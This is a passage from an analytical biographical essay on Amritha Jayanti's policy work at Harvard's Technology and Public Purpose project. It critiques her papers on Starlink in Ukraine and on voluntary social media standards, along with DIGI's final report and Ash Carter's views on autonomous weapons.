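The directive therefore sets out a procedure for approving autonomous weapons and does not ban them. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) complained that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders often cite a requirement for a human in the loop that "doesn't even exist."

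Carter's essay is much more accurate on this point than the clip. He wrote that requiring a "man in the loop" would be "technically ignorant and utterly infeasible," because such machines are meant to act faster than people and often out of contact with them. He pointed out that homing missiles have long steered themselves to their targets. He wanted human judgment built into weapons in other ways. On that view, a weapon could choose its own targets without being "truly autonomous," provided people had exercised enough judgment beforehand, which is not how most people who heard his promise would have understood it.

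It may have honestly described what he would have approved, but later officials could decide differently. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the version reissued in January 2023 revised the policy without radically changing it. The January 2026 memo apparently removed the requirement for human judgment.

The factsheet Jayanti edited makes a mistake similar to Carter's in the clip. In it, Santus and colleagues gave "robust human-in-the-loop systems" as an example of what the directive stressed, two years before Carter dismissed that kind of language in print. It is unclear whether Carter read the factsheet. The documents show that he directed the project Jayanti worked on and mentioned her work in his annual report. The 2023 primer lists him, in memoriam, as its principal investigator. The documents do not show how closely the two worked together, or that they ever wrote anything jointly.

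## Papers on Starlink and social media, and later posts, from 2023

Ash Carter died on October 24, 2022, at age 68 (Capelouto, *Former U.S. defense secretary Ash Carter dies at 68*, 2022). The next morning Douglas Elmendorf, dean of the Kennedy School, announced that Carter had suffered a heart attack. He called the loss "so sudden and so devastating" in his statement, which appears in the Belfer Center's *The Passing of Ash Carter*. Four weeks earlier, Carter had hosted a live remote discussion between Harvard students and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

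In November, Eric Rosenbach and Venkatesh Narayanamurti took over from him as TAPP's faculty directors, according to the Belfer Center (2022). Rosenbach also ran the whole center, and Narayanamurti was director emeritus of its science and technology program. Jayanti stayed on as associate director, the most senior of five staff. The team planned to spend 2023 on the governance of digital platforms and on the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that funds American chipmaking and research.

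On May 5, 2023, TAPP held a summit at a hotel in Harvard Square, partly as a tribute to Carter. Jayanti gave the opening welcome, according to the agenda in the Belfer Center's *Technology and Public Purpose Summit 2023* (2023), and Carter's widow, Stephanie, gave the keynote. Jayanti also wrote the Belfer Center's newsletter report on the event, *Summit Envisions a Future of Public Purpose-Driven Innovation* (2023). More than 175 people came. TAPP's fellows presented work on Alzheimer's drugs, home solar power and online organizations that run on blockchains. AI had no session of its own, but Jayanti noted that one panel discussed whether officials need to use tools like GPT-4 in public services to understand them properly. She ended with a promise to Carter to "carry the torch forward."

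### Starlink in Ukraine

By then the Belfer Center had published Jayanti's *Starlink and the Russia-Ukraine War*, on March 9, 2023, a year into the war. Starlink's satellites fly in low orbit and connect to small terminals on the ground. Two days after the invasion, as blackouts spread, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked Elon Musk for the service on Twitter. Musk replied within twelve hours that it was on, and the first terminals arrived about two days later. By May 2022 about 150,000 Ukrainians were using it every day. The army also used it, including to control drones.

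In September 2022, SpaceX wrote to the Pentagon that it could no longer pay for Starlink service in Ukraine. It estimated that Ukrainian government and military use would cost more than $120 million for the rest of that year and almost $400 million for the next twelve months. In February 2023, it said it would restrict Ukraine's use of Starlink for attacks. Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, said SpaceX had never intended such use and, when asked whether the company had foreseen it, answered, "We didn't think about it."

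Jayanti thought the informal arrangement had benefits. It was much faster than official aid. Hospitals, schools and soldiers could use a mass-market product with little training, and the price was low for such advanced equipment. When Russia attacked the network electronically, SpaceX's engineers defended it, so the Ukrainians didn't have to.

The main risk was that Ukraine had come to depend on one company for critical communications, and no government had secured the supply in advance. Jayanti also worried about a company acting on its own in a war, since governments have reasons to take time deciding what to send. Her last worry was publicity. SpaceX raised $2 billion in 2022 at a valuation of $127 billion, while Musk was enjoying the role of "wartime hero." She wrote that the valuation was "well timed" but did not show that the war had raised it.

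Her most pointed claim is that SpaceX had not been paying most of the cost. She cited the company's own figures, which showed that the United States, Poland and others had paid for about 85% of the terminals and 30% of the connectivity. But that leaves SpaceX paying for about 15% of the terminals and 70% of the connectivity, and the essay doesn't give the relative cost of the two. SpaceX paid less than half of the total only if the connectivity cost less than 1.75 times as much as the terminals.

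Suppose the terminals cost $40 million. SpaceX would have paid 48% of the total if the connectivity cost $60 million, which would make Jayanti right, but 54% if it cost $100 million, which would make her wrong. SpaceX's share tends to rise with time, because a customer buys a terminal once but needs service every month.

Jayanti's claim could well still hold, because the satellites were already in orbit and serving another user in Ukraine may have cost SpaceX much less than it would have charged. But she doesn't make this argument, and her figures can't settle it. They do support the conclusion that other people bought most of the equipment and SpaceX donated most of the service, which is much more generous than she suggests in the essay.

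She also assumed that Washington had agreed to pay some or all of the bill, because Starlink was still working. This was weak evidence, since Musk had said in October 2022 that SpaceX had withdrawn its request and would keep paying. But her guess turned out to be broadly right. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine, though it did not publish the terms.

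Another part of Jayanti's account now looks too favorable to SpaceX. She wrote that the company had allowed offensive use of Starlink for nearly a year without objecting, but in September 2023 Musk said he had refused a Ukrainian request the previous year to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. If so, Ukrainian commanders had been planning operations around a private citizen's judgment for longer than Jayanti knew, which strengthens her case for written terms.

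She wanted governments to build closer relationships with technology companies and to agree on plans for using commercial technology before the next crisis. A contract signed in peacetime could have addressed both problems by setting a price and specifying whether soldiers could use the service to guide drones. It would also have kept deployment fast, because the negotiations would have been over before the war began.

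A contract does much less to reduce dependence. If only one company has enough satellites, a government that signs with it early still relies on it, and has to hope the company would rather honor the contract than fight it in court during a war. A second supplier would remedy that, but Jayanti does not discuss this in the essay. She also does not say who should have signed for Ukraine, which was not an American treaty ally. She suggests in a footnote that Google's and Microsoft's help for Ukraine would make useful comparisons. Without those comparisons, it is hard to know how much of the trouble came from commercial supply in general and how much from Musk.

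### Voluntary standards for social media

Five weeks later, on April 13, 2023, the Belfer Center published *To Break the Standstill of Social Media Governance, We Need Industry Standards*. The paper deals with social media companies, which had been left to govern themselves for nearly twenty years. It was part of DIGI, the platform governance project that Carter had co-chaired. Its recommended citation names only the two Harvard centers behind DIGI, but the list of research in the Belfer Center's *Technology and Public Purpose* credits it to Jayanti alone. She very probably wrote it, though she may have been writing for a group.

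Between 2019 and 2023, members of Congress introduced around 60 bills on problems such as online extremism and unreliable information. None passed, and only about 6% got out of committee. Jayanti blamed partisan politics and lobbying, on which large technology companies spent a record $69 million in 2022. She also blamed corporate secrecy, because lawmakers can't write good rules about harms that only the companies can measure.

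The companies had done more, but they had acted separately. The industry had tested 65 of the 73 proposed remedies DIGI had collected, but only 7% were fully in place across all the companies. Jayanti thought this mattered because the typical user has 6.6 social media accounts, so careful rules on Reddit do little for someone who faces the same harassment on Instagram.

She proposed voluntary industry standards, rules that companies and experts agree on but no law yet requires. A working group from companies, government, universities and civil society would list the risks that standards could realistically reduce. A consortium would then take on each risk, ideally under a single standards body, and agree on how to measure it and what counts as good practice. Companies would train staff to take part. Once the standards were in use, Congress could write them into law and give a regulator the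 power to enforce them.

Jayanti argued that companies had mostly self-interested reasons to join. They would share the cost of research, and parents might trust platforms that all followed the same rules for children. A company whose own method became the standard would already comply with it. If American firms did nothing, the European Union and Britain would write the rules for them.

None of the 60 platform bills passed, but only about one would have passed at the 2% success rate that the 2023 AI primer gave for federal AI bills. Congress ignores most bills on most subjects. This supports her view that waiting for Congress is a poor plan, but not the idea that platform bills are unusually likely to fail.

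The count of remedies also doesn't explain why companies stopped at testing, which is a bigger problem. Each company may have been afraid to act alone while its rivals carried on as before, in which case a shared standard would help a lot. But the remedies may have worked and cost too much in advertising revenue, in which case companies have no more reason to adopt them as a standard than before. Some remedies may not have worked.

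### The Pharmacopeia precedent

Jayanti's main historical example is the United States Pharmacopeia. In 1820 eleven physicians who were worried about the quality of medicines met in Washington and founded the organization. It set standards for the purity, strength and labeling of drugs and published them in a reference book. In 1906 the Pure Food and Drug Act made these standards a legal requirement, and the agency that enforced the law became the FDA. In this case voluntary standards led to law, and the law was probably better because it was based on a tested technical book.

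The Pharmacopeia took 86 years to become law. MySpace, the first social network with a million monthly users, opened in 2003. News Corporation bought it for $580 million in 2005 and sold it for $35 million in 2011, according to the Democracy and Internet Governance Initiative's *Towards Digital Platforms and Public Purpose* (2023). A standard that took even a tenth as long as the Pharmacopeia to become law could arrive after the platform it was written for had gone.

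Jayanti conceded that standards are not "a perfect or a quick fix" and that developing them is "extremely tedious." This is hard to reconcile with her earlier claim that industry-led standards can move at close to the speed of innovation. Her better reply is that nobody has to start from nothing. The International Organization for Standardization already has 168 national members and established procedures. One could add that nineteenth-century drug makers did not have European regulators about to act first. The drug example is therefore no reason to expect a law to take 86 years this time, or to expect one in five years rather than thirty.

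Physicians, not drug manufacturers, wrote the standard, and I would argue that this matters more than the delay.

A doctor who prescribes opium wants it to be pure, and loses nothing if a careless manufacturer has to spend more. Jayanti presents the case as an example of self-regulation, but it is closer to customers setting rules for suppliers. The equivalent for social media would be a standard for teenagers' accounts written by pediatricians and teachers. Her working groups include outsiders, but she calls the process "industry-led" and never says whose view would prevail if Meta and the pediatricians disagreed.

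Drug purity is also much easier to define. If a chemist tests a bottle and finds half the stated dose, another chemist will get the same result. No such test exists for how much a video feed has contributed to a girl's depression.

### Rules that companies can leave

Jayanti accepted that voluntary standards are "only as strong as the weakest link," and her own examples show how quickly companies can drop voluntary safeguards under commercial pressure, which is when a voluntary standard would have to hold. Meta dissolved its Responsible Innovation Team in late 2022, and Microsoft closed its Ethics & Society team in March 2023. By her account, Google released its chatbot Bard earlier than planned because Microsoft was moving fast with OpenAI's models.

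She answered that the law would come later and bind the companies that had stayed out. That would work, but it depends on Congress acting. Good standards would give Congress some of the information she said it lacked, but they would not reduce lobbying money or partisan conflict, which she also listed as obstacles. A company that disliked a standard could also lobby against making it law. The plan is most convincing if Congress has been failing mainly because it doesn't know what to require.

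She pointed to three existing efforts as a promising start. In the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), advertisers, agencies and platforms worked on common standards for online advertising, including on hate speech. The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board had a content moderation project, and the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership develops best practices for digital companies.

GARM lasted only sixteen more months. In August 2024 Musk's company X, formerly Twitter, sued GARM's parent organization, the World Federation of Advertisers, alleging an illegal advertising boycott, and the federation shut GARM down within days. When competitors agree on rules for doing business, anyone who loses money because of the rules can accuse them of collusion, and a small standards group may not be able to afford the defense even if it would win. The paper does not discuss this danger. Standards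 for platforms may still be possible, but a serious attempt would need legal protection from the start, which probably means government help much earlier than Jayanti planned.

Congress has meanwhile shown that it can sometimes act first. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Jayanti had named the release of sexual material without consent as one of the harms that standards should address. The two parties could agree on this subject unusually easily, so the act is weak evidence that Congress could pass a comprehensive law.

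### DIGI's final report

DIGI published its final report in July 2023, after two years of work and consultation with more than 100 experts and other interested people. Its researchers wanted to move the American debate away from free speech and toward risk. They listed seven kinds of risk: to health and safety, finances, privacy, reputation, working life, sovereignty, and public goods such as local news. Each can affect an individual or a community. For example, a phishing scam on Facebook Marketplace is a financial risk to an individual, while lenders who use social media data to target vulnerable people with predatory loans put a community at financial risk.

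The researchers deliberately left misinformation off the list and treated it as a cause of harm rather than a harm in itself, so a false post about a herb that "induces abortions" counts as a risk to physical safety. They hoped both parties would find it easier to discuss children's health than who decides what is true.

This is a sensible way to begin a conversation, but once everybody agrees that a post is dangerous, somebody still has to decide whether to take it down. The report suggests "robust systems to discard high-risk content," and people whose posts are removed will complain about free speech whatever the category is called.

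The more useful part of the report called for platforms to disclose much more information, by choice or by law, and for common ways of measuring harm. Platforms hold detailed data on how their products affect people but treat it as proprietary, so outside researchers often rely on users' own estimates of how long they spend online. The report noted that marketers already measure in fine detail how people respond to posts, and proposed using similar methods for the public's benefit. These proposals fill a gap in the April paper, because a standard for reducing harm is of little use if nobody outside the company can tell whether harm has fallen.

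The researchers argued that companies can see the value of disclosure, citing the 2014 push by Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Apple for the right to publish information about government demands for user data. The comparison is poor because those disclosures made the government look intrusive and the companies look like their users' defenders, whereas a study linking Instagram to depression would make the company look harmful to its users.

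The report is also inconsistent about how strong the evidence of harm is. Early on, it attributes a significant rise in teenage depression to social media's addictive features, but later it says, correctly, that cause is difficult to establish because unhappy people may also spend more time online. The later position better supports disclosure, since there would be less need for the data if the harms were already proven.

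Even DIGI's own counts had changed since April. The final report listed 70 initial proposals, six of them untested by the industry, and said that none had been fully implemented. In April, DIGI had listed 73 proposals, with eight untested and 7% fully implemented. A different version of the index might explain the totals, but 7% and none can't both be right for the same remedies at the same time. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but the figures still support the general point that companies try many remedies and adopt very few.

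The Democracy and Internet Governance Initiative's report does not name Jayanti. Its acknowledgements credit TAPP, the initiative's two chairs, and a project at the Shorenstein Center, and thank the researchers without naming them. But the passages on standards repeat the April paper almost word for word, including its account of how voluntary rules would become law. If she wrote that paper, she also wrote part of this report. There is little basis for crediting her with the risk framework or the disclosure proposals, which could have come from anyone on the two teams.

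### The end of TAPP

The final report was among TAPP's last publications. The project was "no longer active" as of summer 2023, according to the Belfer Center's *Annual Report 2023* (2024), which does not explain why. Carter's death may have been the reason, though the project had welcomed new fellows that year and nothing in its plans for 2023 suggested it would close. The Belfer Center's project page, *Technology and Public Purpose*, now describes the project's work in the past tense.

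The annual report still lists Jayanti as associate director, under Rosenbach, and gives no departure date. She held the post at the time of the summit in May and most likely stayed until the project closed or shortly before. It is unclear where she worked next, or whether she has spoken publicly about AI since.
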